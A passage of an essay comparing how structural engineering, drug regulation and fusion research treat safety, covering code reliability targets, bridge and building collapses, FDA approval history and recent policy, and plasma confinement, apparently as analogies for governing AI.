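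The numerical target therefore described existing practice before it became a requirement. Engineers had already made safety part of their success criterion without knowing what probability of failure they were accepting. Calibration made the margin more consistent from one design to the next and gave later committees a specific number to debate, but it could not show that the average level was right. The National Academies likewise say that nobody knows exactly what failure rate American society would accept for buildings and bridges, though engineers believe that the present codes achieve an acceptable one in most cases.

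### The targets in current codes

American engineers still use this approach. The 1982 edition of the national standard was the first to include the new load factors, and its successor, ASCE 7, states its targets. For an ordinary building, the target index is 3.0 for failures that give some warning, such as a steel beam that bends a long way before it breaks. Maguire and colleagues translate this into about one failure in 30,000 years. They suggest that if the United States has perhaps 10,000 communities, snow should cause failures in about one of them every three years.

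The European design standards, the Eurocodes, have a central target of 3.8 for the reliability index over 50 years. Formichi, who chairs the responsible committee, stresses in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’* (2025) that national authorities make the final choice. The United States has a separate target for earthquakes, which *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* in STRUCTURE magazine compares with the others.

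| Code and case | What counts as failure | Probability in 50 years | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCE 7-22, ordinary building, loads other than earthquakes | One part reaches its limit, with warning | About 1.3 in 1,000 | About 3 in 100,000 |
| ASCE 7-22, earthquakes | The building collapses | 1 in 100 | About 2 in 10,000 |
| Eurocodes, central target | A part reaches its limit | About 7 in 100,000 | About 1.4 in 1 million |

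The European and American committees made different assumptions about how loads and strengths vary, so European buildings aren't necessarily twenty times safer, even though the European target for ordinary loads looks almost twenty times as strict.

Some designs that satisfy the code still fall below the target. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculated the reliability index for 810 design situations. The Eurocodes let each country choose among three formulas for combining loads, and these gave average indices of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48. Under the formula with the highest average, individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and about 3 in 1 million. Another study, *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes*, found averages generally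 above the target, but also a wide scatter and a significant share of designs below it.

Köhler and colleagues showed that separate factors for wind, snow and occupancy would nearly halve the scatter, but the snow factor would have to rise from 1.5 to 2.35. Formichi quotes three reasons for caution: the theory is open to question, the existing factors have no bad record, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. For the practising engineer, then, a design succeeds if its factored strength is at least equal to the factored load. The people who write that requirement use the target probability as a guide, and they treat it more loosely than the engineer treats the requirement.

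### Bridge disasters, licences and the law

Engineers learned what to include in these calculations partly from bridges that fell. In May 1847 a cast-iron railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester, designed by Robert Stephenson, broke under a train and killed five people. The British government appointed a royal commission to study the use of iron in railway structures. In December 1876 a railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, gave way in a snowstorm, and about 90 people died. Three years later the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a gale with a train on it, killing everyone on board, probably about 75 people. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. A government committee then recommended that railway bridges be strong enough for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, and later designers had to include wind load in their calculations.

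The Quebec Bridge, over the St Lawrence River, was meant to have the longest span in the world. On 29 August 1907 it collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers. The designers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the bridge's own weight, so some parts carried more load than they had assumed. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, learned of the extra weight after much of the steel had been made, and he judged the higher stresses acceptable. In the weeks before the collapse, engineers on the site noticed some of the large compression members bending. They argued about the cause while work went on. A royal commission blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and by Peter Szlapka, the chief designer.

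Cooper's decision shows how a required margin can become negotiable. The bridge exceeded his limit on stress, and a redesign would have been slow and expensive, so he raised the limit.

Only some engineering licensing laws were responses to such disasters, though people often tell the history that way. Wyoming, the first American state to license engineers, did so in 1907 because unqualified people were preparing maps for water rights. Several Canadian provinces passed licensing laws from 1920 onwards. Texas passed its law in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 people, most of them children. By the middle of the century, every American state had a licensing law. A licensed engineer must generally take personal responsibility for the plans for a public building or bridge, and she can lose her licence if the work is negligent.

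The ethical duty to hold public safety paramount came later still. The American Society of Civil Engineers' first code of ethics, adopted in 1914, dealt mainly with engineers' duties to clients and to one another, and the society did not add the public safety duty until the 1970s. By then engineers had been dividing strengths by safety factors for more than a century, so the margin cannot have come from licensing or the ethical code. Both did make it riskier for an engineer to give up the margin.

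Building codes gave the safety margin legal force. A committee of researchers, officials, companies and trade associations writes the American loading standard, which is voluntary until lawmakers adopt a building code that refers to it. Germany and many other European countries have made the Eurocodes part of their regulations, according to *The Second-Generation Eurocodes*, an article from the German building authority DIBt. An owner who wants a cheaper beam than the code permits therefore has to find an engineer willing to design it and then get the plans past a public official.

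### Who sets the limit, and what it costs

Safety can be built into the definition of a working structure even when the permitted probability of failure is above zero. How the committees choose that limit matters more, because cost enters into the choice. Under the new Eurocode, they are to consider the consequences of failure, the public's aversion to it and the expense of reducing the risk. Ellingwood likewise describes designs much more reliable than the target as needlessly expensive.

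Making a beam stronger costs little while it is still a drawing, but can cost a great deal once it is inside an occupied building. For that reason the JCSS's *Target Reliability*, guidance from an international committee on structural safety, recommends that the target for existing structures usually be lower, even though a falling floor is just as dangerous to the people inside. Structural engineering therefore combines two of the arrangements described earlier. Committees weigh safety against cost when they write the code, and designers then treat the result as a fixed condition, so the trade-off is not left to someone with a client, a budget and a deadline.

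The ordinary American standard for earthquake design aims to protect people. A building that meets it may be so badly damaged in a strong earthquake that its owner has to demolish it, but it has done what the code required if it stays up long enough for everyone to leave. The standard also accepts some risk of collapse, which ideCAD, a maker of structural design software, lists as 10% for ordinary buildings and 2.5% for the most essential ones in the strongest shaking the standard considers.

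Like the closure of a corroded bridge that could still carry traffic, this standard is good evidence that engineers value safety separately from function, though someone who expects a working building to be usable the next morning will find the standard poor.

Committees also decide which dangers to leave out. The 2022 American standard was the first to include tornado loads, and it applies them only to buildings whose failure would have unusually serious consequences, which excludes most homes, shops and factories. It covers the weaker tornadoes, whereas the one that wrecked a candle factory in Mayfield, Kentucky, in December 2021 was so strong that a building there would be hit by one like it only about once in 100,000 years. Press reports attributed the narrow scope to builders' worries about cost. A member of the committee told STRUCTURE magazine that the reports had misquoted people,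 and that a study had shown that tornado loads would not have changed the design of ordinary buildings.

### How buildings actually fail

Buildings rarely collapse in the United States. In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009, excerpted on Bookmate), the surgeon Atul Gawande cites a 2003 Ohio State University study that put serious building failures, meaning the partial or total collapse of a building in use, at about 20 a year. Gawande compares this with a stock of roughly 113 million homes and commercial buildings, which gives a yearly rate below 2 in 10 million. The rate is rough because the stock counts some flats as buildings and the study may have missed collapses that attracted little notice.

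That rate is more than a hundred times lower than the American target of 3 in 100,000, but the two numbers measure different things. The target is for a single part reaching its limit, and when one beam yields, its neighbours often take over the load. Designers also tend to round up. The low rate is good evidence that the whole system of codes, training and inspection works, but it doesn't confirm the calculated probabilities.

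The calculation also makes no allowance for gross human error, as Formichi notes of the Eurocode, though such error is a major cause of collapse. The code assumes that competent people designed the structure, builders followed the drawings and owners will maintain it. It also requires robustness, which means that an unforeseen event should not cause damage out of proportion to the event itself. But it assumes that most structures that follow the Eurocodes are already robust enough, and designers take extra measures only if an authority or the parties to a project specify them.

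Champlain Towers South, a block of 136 flats in Surfside, Florida, shows what can happen when those assumptions are false. Part of the 40-year-old building collapsed on 24 June 2021, without a storm or explosion, killing 98 people. NIST concluded that the margins against failure had been too narrow from the start (*NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse of Champlain Towers South*, 2026).

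The collapse began in the pool deck, a concrete slab that rested on columns above the garage. In early June the slab broke around one of the columns, and about two weeks later around another. The rest of the deck held up the broken areas for a while. Residents noticed a cracked planter, a gate that jammed and water running down a column. When the deck finally fell, it tore away from the tower and damaged two joints that each carried 13 storeys. Those joints were also vulnerable, because their concrete was weaker than that of the columns above and below and they had few of the steel ties that keep a column's reinforcing bars from buckling.

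To find the causes, investigators examined hundreds of pieces of the wreckage and loaded eight full-size copies of the deck's connections until they broke. In its video presentation, NIST reports that parts of the original design had less than half the strength that the codes of the time required. The builders weakened the deck further by setting the upper steel bars about two inches below the surface of the slab instead of three quarters of an inch, spacing them too widely and running too few of them over the columns. Heavy planters that the drawings did not show, and a layer of sand and paving, later added to the load. Corrosion probably removed what strength was left.

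The investigators also found some limitations in the codes of the period, but most of the shortfall came from failure to follow them. The pool deck did not meet the profession's own criterion for success even when it was new. It still carried its load for four decades, so the owners saw no sign of the problem in everyday use. A correct check of the original drawings would have revealed the weakness in the design, and an inspection before the builders poured the concrete could have caught the misplaced steel. The investigators found no records showing whether the design engineer had approved the changes or whether an inspector had seen them.

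## Medicines: benefit and harm judged together before sale

An engineer with the right drawings can calculate that a slab is too weak before anyone pours the concrete, but a new drug's chemical formula does not reliably show whether it will help patients or poison them. Drug companies have to find out by experiment, first on cells and animals and then on people. In most countries they may not sell the drug until a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, has examined the results.

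By law, the FDA may approve a new drug only if it is safe and effective for the uses on its label. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guide for companies, explains both terms. A drug is effective if there is "substantial evidence" that it does what its maker claims, so a harmless pill that does nothing fails. Since every drug can have bad effects, a drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, and even one that sometimes kills may be approved on that basis.

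### Tests in the laboratory, in animals and in people

Researchers first check whether a substance does anything useful to cells or animals, and at what dose it starts to damage them. The therapeutic index summarises the gap between the two doses:

therapeutic index = TD₅₀ / ED₅₀

TD₅₀ is the dose that is toxic to half of the subjects, and ED₅₀ is the dose that is effective in half of them. If 10 milligrams of a drug works in half the subjects and 100 milligrams poisons half, its therapeutic index, TD₅₀ divided by ED₅₀, is 10. A high index leaves room for error, but lithium and the heart drug digoxin leave so little that doctors measure the level of the drug in the patient's blood.

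The index has the same weakness as the engineers' old factor of safety: it compares two typical values and leaves out the spread around them. Suppose patients take 30 milligrams of the drug with an index of 10. If they differ little in sensitivity, that dose might help more than 99% of them and poison about 0.1%. If they differ a lot, it might help 86% and poison 11%.

With some drugs, the benefit and the harm come from the same effect. Warfarin prevents dangerous clots by making the blood clot less easily, which also makes patients more likely to bleed. A stronger dose therefore gives more protection against clots but also a higher risk of bleeding. This differs from a dike, where function and safety are lost in the same event.

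If the animal results look acceptable, the company sends them to the FDA with a plan for human trials, which usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give rising doses to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to see how the body handles the drug and how much people can tolerate. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to find out whether it seems to work, and at what dose. In phase 3, they randomly assign several hundred to several thousand patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a dummy pill or the best existing treatment, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. The trials the company mainly relies on to make its case are called pivotal trials.

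Developers therefore look for harm before they know whether a drug works, and they abandon many candidates because of the harm they find. AstraZeneca reviewed the projects it had ended between 2005 and 2010 and found that it had stopped about four-fifths of those that ended before human trials for safety reasons. Of the projects it stopped late in phase 2, nearly nine in ten failed for lack of efficacy. Across the industry, Richard Harrison's count of phase 2 and phase 3 failures from 2013 to 2015, in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, attributed 52% to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety. The two causes overlap more than these percentages show, because a drug that was too toxic to give at a high dose may be recorded as ineffective if it did too little at a low one.

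### Weighing harm against benefit

Suppose a new drug cuts deaths from a disease from 60% to 40% but causes severe, nonfatal harm to 10% of the patients who take it. For every 1,000 patients treated, 200 who would have died survive, and 100 suffer severe harm. Most patients with the disease would want the drug. If the drug cured only headaches, it would still severely harm 100 of every 1,000 patients, and no regulator would approve it.

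A fixed limit on harm could not give both answers. At a limit of 5%, the regulator would reject the drug for the fatal disease and 200 people in every 1,000 would die for want of it. At a limit of 15%, the headache cure would pass. The regulator needs something closer to

approve if B − λH > 0

where B is the benefit, H is the harm, and λ is again the exchange rate. For the fatal disease, B is 200 deaths prevented and H is 100 severe harms, so the drug passes as long as one severe harm counts for less than two deaths. For headaches, it passes only if one severe harm counts for less than ten headaches. Approval is thus a condition of success, but the condition applies to a weighted balance and not to risk alone.

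The FDA does not publish a value for λ and decides case by case. According to the FDA's guide, reviewers consider how serious the disease is and how well existing treatments deal with it. If a second drug cut deaths to 40% and severely harmed only 1% of patients, the case for the first would largely disappear, except for people the second did not help. Reviewers also tolerate less risk in a preventive medicine, since the people who take it may be healthy. If a drug fails the test overall, the company can sometimes make it pass by lowering the dose or restricting the label to the patients who benefit most.

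The patient who takes on a drug's risks usually also gets its benefits, but the agency counts some harm to other people too. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never meant to take them. It also weighs benefit and harm for the intended patients as a group, so it may reject a drug that some of them would choose to take, knowing the risks.

Thalidomide shows how much the case for selling a drug depends on its use. Around 1960 doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women as a sedative and for nausea, and thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman quoted an FDA lawyer's remark that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The FDA did later approve it, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple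 myeloma, a cancer of the blood-forming marrow. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The drug was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but it now had a benefit worth the risk, and these rules gave doctors a way to keep it from pregnant women.

### How American law came to require proof

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was the first general federal law on food and drugs. Its rules on medicines dealt mainly with false claims about their contents, and companies could sell most new drugs without seeking approval. In The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the toxicologist Paul Wax explains that sellers had to be somewhat truthful about their products, but that the law did not address safety or efficacy.

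In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent that made up 72% of the mixture, and flavoured it with raspberry extract. The company's control laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance and approved it. Massengill then shipped 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide around the country. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, some of whom had taken it only for a sore throat.

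The product had passed every test that its maker thought relevant. The FDA had no power to act against a drug for being deadly, so inspectors seized the bottles for mislabelling, because an "elixir" customarily contained ethanol and this one did not. They recovered all but about six gallons. According to The Scientist, they may have saved as many as 4,000 lives.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the deaths sped up a reform that was already under way. Most people had long agreed that the 1906 law was obsolete, and by 1937 they had settled most of their arguments over its replacement, but the bill had stalled. The new Act required a company to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

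Congress had asked for proof of safety but not of efficacy. George Larrick, then commissioner of the FDA, testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have forced insulin and nitroglycerin off the market. The agency had therefore announced that it would consider whether a lifesaving drug worked. But it could not require companies to submit evidence of efficacy, so it often had to weigh a drug's benefit against its harm with good information only about the harm.

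In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, thought the testing was inadequate and refused to approve the drug. The United States escaped most of the disaster that struck Europe, but the law still allowed companies to hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets went to 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 624 of the patients were pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets. The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

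Senator Estes Kefauver had already been holding hearings on drug prices, advertising and the weak evidence that many medicines worked. After thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Companies now had to show efficacy through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", get clearance before testing a drug on people, and obtain the subjects' consent. New drugs were also no longer approved automatically if the FDA had not objected within 60 days.

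The law required safety first and efficacy 24 years later, whereas people usually get a product working before they make it safe. Thalidomide's danger was unrelated to how well it worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under the 1938 rules. Even so, the efficacy requirement improved safety judgments, because a regulator who does not know how much good a drug does cannot judge how much harm is acceptable. An ineffective drug can also kill a patient who takes it instead of one that works.

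### Dietary supplements

Dietary supplements in the United States give some idea of what happens without approval. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell vitamins, herbs and many other substances without showing the FDA that they are safe or that they work. It has to notify the agency about some new ingredients, and it may not claim to treat a disease. If a supplement seems dangerous, the FDA has to show that it is. Supplements containing ephedra, a plant stimulant, stayed on sale until 2004, despite years of reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

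Whether a product is sold as a supplement or a drug has little to do with its chemistry. Red yeast rice can contain monacolin K, the same molecule as lovastatin, a prescription drug for high cholesterol. The FDA regards products with more than a trace of it as unapproved drugs, but it has to find them on sale before it can act. The sleep hormone melatonin is sold in American supermarkets but is a prescription medicine in Britain. When Pieter Cohen and colleagues tested 25 brands of melatonin gummies in 2023, they found that 22 were inaccurately labeled. One product contained no melatonin, and the others contained between 74% and 347% of the amount on the label.

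Some supplement sellers secretly add pharmaceutical drugs to their products. Tucker and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2018, counted 776 supplements with hidden drug ingredients in the FDA's warnings from 2007 to 2016. Most were sold for sexual enhancement, weight loss or building muscle. Several contained sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, which can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure in people who take nitrates for heart disease. The count includes only products the FDA caught, so it can't be used to work out what share of all supplements contain hidden drugs.

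Geller and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States, about 2,150 of which lead to hospital admission. The total is less than 5% of the number of emergency visits caused by medicines, but medicines are far more powerful and sick people take them, so the comparison doesn't show that supplements are the better-run field. The number of injuries also doesn't show how many approval would prevent. The findings on contents are stronger evidence, because an approved drug's maker has to show the regulator what is in the pill and that each batch will be the same.

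### What approval costs

The 1962 amendments made bringing a drug to market much more laborious. In 1938 the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a preparation of epinephrine. It needed 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Meanwhile, fewer new drugs appeared. American companies introduced 233 new chemical entities, meaning active substances not previously on the market, in the five years to 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 in the five after that.

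In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the amendments had done patients more harm than good. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work. He found little sign of this and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million from reduced competition. On those figures, their net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year. Peltzman was more tentative about safety, but suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a somewhat higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

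FDA officials replied at Senate hearings that year. They pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and argued that Peltzman should have counted only important new drugs, whose numbers had held steady. They also said they did not know how to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman answered that he was not a pharmacologist and that his case rested partly on drugs that the law had prevented from being developed, which nobody could name.

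He mentioned practolol, a heart drug then on sale in Britain that suited some patients with asthma better than the American alternative. Within a few years doctors found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, sometimes causing blindness or death, and its maker withdrew it from general use. One bad example does not refute an argument about averages, but it shows that drugs available abroad cannot all be counted as lost benefits.

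Peltzman's assumption about waste also looks doubtful. After 1962 the FDA had to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had ruled 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The expert ratings Peltzman consulted put the share below 10%, though he counted new substances and the FDA counted products, many of them combinations of older drugs.

*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, was the most careful reply on innovation. Peltzman had used the demand for drugs before 1962 to predict how many new ones would have appeared without the amendments, and had blamed the law for the entire shortfall. They objected that some of it might have had other causes. For example, chemists might have used up the easy discoveries, or companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide regardless of the law. They used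 Britain as a comparison because it shared the same science and had also suffered from thalidomide, but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline. After adjusting the American figures for that decline, they estimated that the amendments had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. The true effect may have been larger, because Britain also tightened its rules somewhat in 1963, but the comparison rests on only two years of British data from before the change. Peltzman was probably right that the law slowed innovation a good deal, but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

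None of this settles whether American caution did more good than harm. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who compared individual drugs in the two countries, thought it had done more harm. He proposed keeping approval but releasing drugs sooner and watching them more closely afterwards. His evidence influenced the FDA more than Peltzman's did. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. It later removed some of the bottlenecks.

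Regulators also have an incentive to be too cautious. If they approve a bad drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. People who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have helped them. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, said that the agency could not find a single hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug.

### Harms that appear after approval

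Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, researchers have about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries. If it injures one in 10,000, the chance is about 74%. Once a million people take the drug, a one-in-10,000 risk produces about 100 injuries.

In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later issued a safety communication or added its most serious kind of warning to the label, or the drug was withdrawn over safety. Only three were withdrawn. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, under accelerated approval. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69%), typically about two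 years after approval, and two left the market for safety reasons. This share is higher than Downing's, but the two are not directly comparable because it also counts ordinary new warnings.

Most of these drugs stayed on sale because their benefits still outweighed the harms that doctors now knew about. Some people propose approval before sale as a model for AI. In medicine, that approval begins a longer process in which the regulator keeps revising its judgment.

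### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has been trying to approve drugs faster. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace much animal testing with computer models and human cells, starting with antibody drugs. That June it introduced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, promising to review those drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve.

A larger change followed in February 2026, when the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one pivotal trial would now normally be enough if other evidence supported it. For decades the agency had generally expected two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. They acknowledged that a second trial strongly protects against approving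 a drug because of a lucky result. A drug that does nothing has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only 6 in 10,000 in two. But they argued that researchers now understand much better how drugs act in the body, and that two badly designed trials are weaker evidence than one good one.

The second trial matters more when more of the drugs that reach this stage are useless. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter pivotal trials, half of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If one trial is enough, about 450 good drugs and 12 useless ones pass. If each drug must succeed twice, 405 good drugs and probably no useless ones pass, so patients lose 45 good drugs because of the extra trial. Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 work. With one trial, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so one approved drug in five does nothing. Supporting evidence would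 catch some of these, but so many drugs fail late for lack of efficacy that companies' understanding of how their drugs work is evidently fallible.

Dropping a trial also reduces what the FDA knows about safety. If each trial gives the drug to 1,500 people, the chance of missing a harm that affects one in 1,000 rises from about 5% with two trials to about 22% with one. Prasad and Makary said the agency would collect more data after approval. That could make up for some of the lost information, but only after patients have started taking the drugs.

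In practice, the FDA had been moving toward approval on a single pivotal trial for years. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with only one. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies behind each approval had been falling since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that Robert Califf, a former commissioner, considered the new approach reasonable but wanted far more detail than a short article could give. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer work for many years, said the change and how it was made public were among his reasons for leaving in 2025.

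Some rare diseases have too few patients for even one ordinary trial. Draft guidance from the same month sets out how companies might win approval for treatments tailored to individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). In October the FDA (2026) began a wider effort to rethink how companies develop drugs for rare diseases.

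By law, a drug must still have substantial evidence of efficacy, and its benefits must still outweigh its risks, but the FDA now normally asks for less evidence and has fewer people to examine it. Prasad and Makary promised that reviewers would study the one remaining trial more closely. In November 2026, however, the FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary had resigned by then, and the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. On 30 November the government named Sara Brenner acting commissioner, and some analysts said the agency would probably have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

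## Fusion and fission: when losing control also stops the machine

Regulators have to decide how much harm to accept from a medicine, but fusion engineers don't face that decision for the accident outsiders tend to fear most. If they lose control of the fuel, it cools within seconds and the reaction stops. Russell chose fusion as his model for AI because fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job. Whether the model fits AI depends on their reason for doing so.

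### Hot, dense and held together

In fusion, light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones. The easiest reaction to start uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which combine into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass turns into energy. The neutron carries about four-fifths of that energy.

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which requires extremely hot fuel. The fuel must also be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it must keep its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as was used to heat it. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, and contact with a solid wall would cool it at once. Physicists confine it in two main ways. They can hold a thin plasma in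 a ring-shaped chamber with strong magnetic fields, or they can crush a tiny capsule of fuel with lasers so quickly that some of it fuses before it flies apart.

In 1955 John Lawson, who worked on Britain's then secret fusion research, calculated how good the confinement has to be. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, set out the modern version, which compares the heat that each cubic metre of plasma gains and loses. For a magnetic machine, the plasma can keep itself hot without outside heating if

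¼n²⟨σv⟩ε ≥ Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

The left side is the heat from newly made helium nuclei. It leaves out the neutrons, which have no electric charge and so escape through the magnetic field without heating the plasma. Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily they fuse at temperature T, and ε is the energy of each helium nucleus. The first term on the right is the energy the plasma radiates, mostly as X-rays, and C is a constant. The second is the heat that leaks out. A cubic metre of plasma contains 3nT of heat, and τ is the energy confinement time, the time in which that much heat escapes.

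Rearranging the condition gives

nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩ε − 4C√T)

Physicists call nTτ the triple product and call the condition for self-heating the Lawson criterion. They measure temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, ⟨σv⟩ grows about as fast as T², so the right side hardly changes. Its minimum is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ at 14 keV, and physicists usually round the threshold to 3 × 10²¹.

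Suppose a plasma has a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is about 250,000 times thinner than air, and a temperature of 15 keV. The required confinement time is then

τ = 3 × 10²¹ / (10²⁰ × 15) = 2 seconds

Each cubic metre of this plasma contains about 0.72 megajoules of heat, enough to bring two litres of cold water to the boil. The helium nuclei supply about 0.38 megawatts and radiation removes 0.02, leaving 0.36 to replace the heat that leaks out. If the 0.72 megajoules take two seconds to escape, gains and losses balance.

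Doubling the density would halve the time needed. But more time cannot make up for a low temperature. Below 4.3 keV, the plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply, so it cannot sustain itself even if it loses no heat in any other way.

### What the fusion records measure

Researchers also report the gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, has achieved a gain above 1. It first did so in December 2022, when it delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel and released 3.15. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, reports that a shot on 7 April 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a gain of 4.13. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that this was still the record in October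 2026. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, so even the best result released fusion energy equal to only around 3% of the electricity used.

Magnetic machines have not come as close. The best tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that also drive a large electric current through the plasma, reached triple products of 6 to 8 × 10²⁰ in the 1990s, a fifth to a quarter of the threshold. JET, a European tokamak in England, achieved a gain of 0.64 in 1997. In 2023, shortly before it closed, it released 69 megajoules in one pulse, though with a gain of only 0.37 (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*).

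Recent progress has mostly been in holding a good plasma for longer. *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, reports that the German machine reached a record triple product for long pulses in May 2025 and sustained it for 43 seconds. The institute added an update a few weeks later, after JET's scientists pointed out that they had equally good unpublished results lasting up to 60 seconds. *Tokamak level performance in the optimized stellarator Wendelstein 7-X* (2026) describes a different experiment, which held a triple product of 1.1 × 10²⁰ steady for 1.9 seconds, still about 27 times too low. The French tokamak WEST kept a plasma going for 1,337 seconds in 2025, but duration alone is not evidence of net power. The next large steps are SPARC, a private American tokamak that its builders hope to start in 2027,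 and ITER, an international tokamak in France that should begin research in 2034.

The records for gain, temperature, duration and the triple product all describe performance, much as a benchmark score does in AI, and none of them measures harm to anyone. Fusion researchers have judged their progress by the Lawson criterion for seventy years, and they know that it leaves safety out. Wurzel and Hsu list safety among the considerations that are "entirely independent of but equally important as the Lawson criterion".

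### Why researchers work on confinement

The history of TFTR, a large tokamak at Princeton, shows why fusion researchers spent so much time on confinement. Zweben, in *Dreams of Fusion Energy*, recalls that its confinement time was about half a second at first but fell to a twentieth of a second when the operators applied more heating. After years of trial and error, they got 10 megawatts of fusion power from 40 megawatts of heating, far short of the design goal. The machine did not perform without better confinement, so even a physicist who cared nothing about public safety would have worked on the problem.

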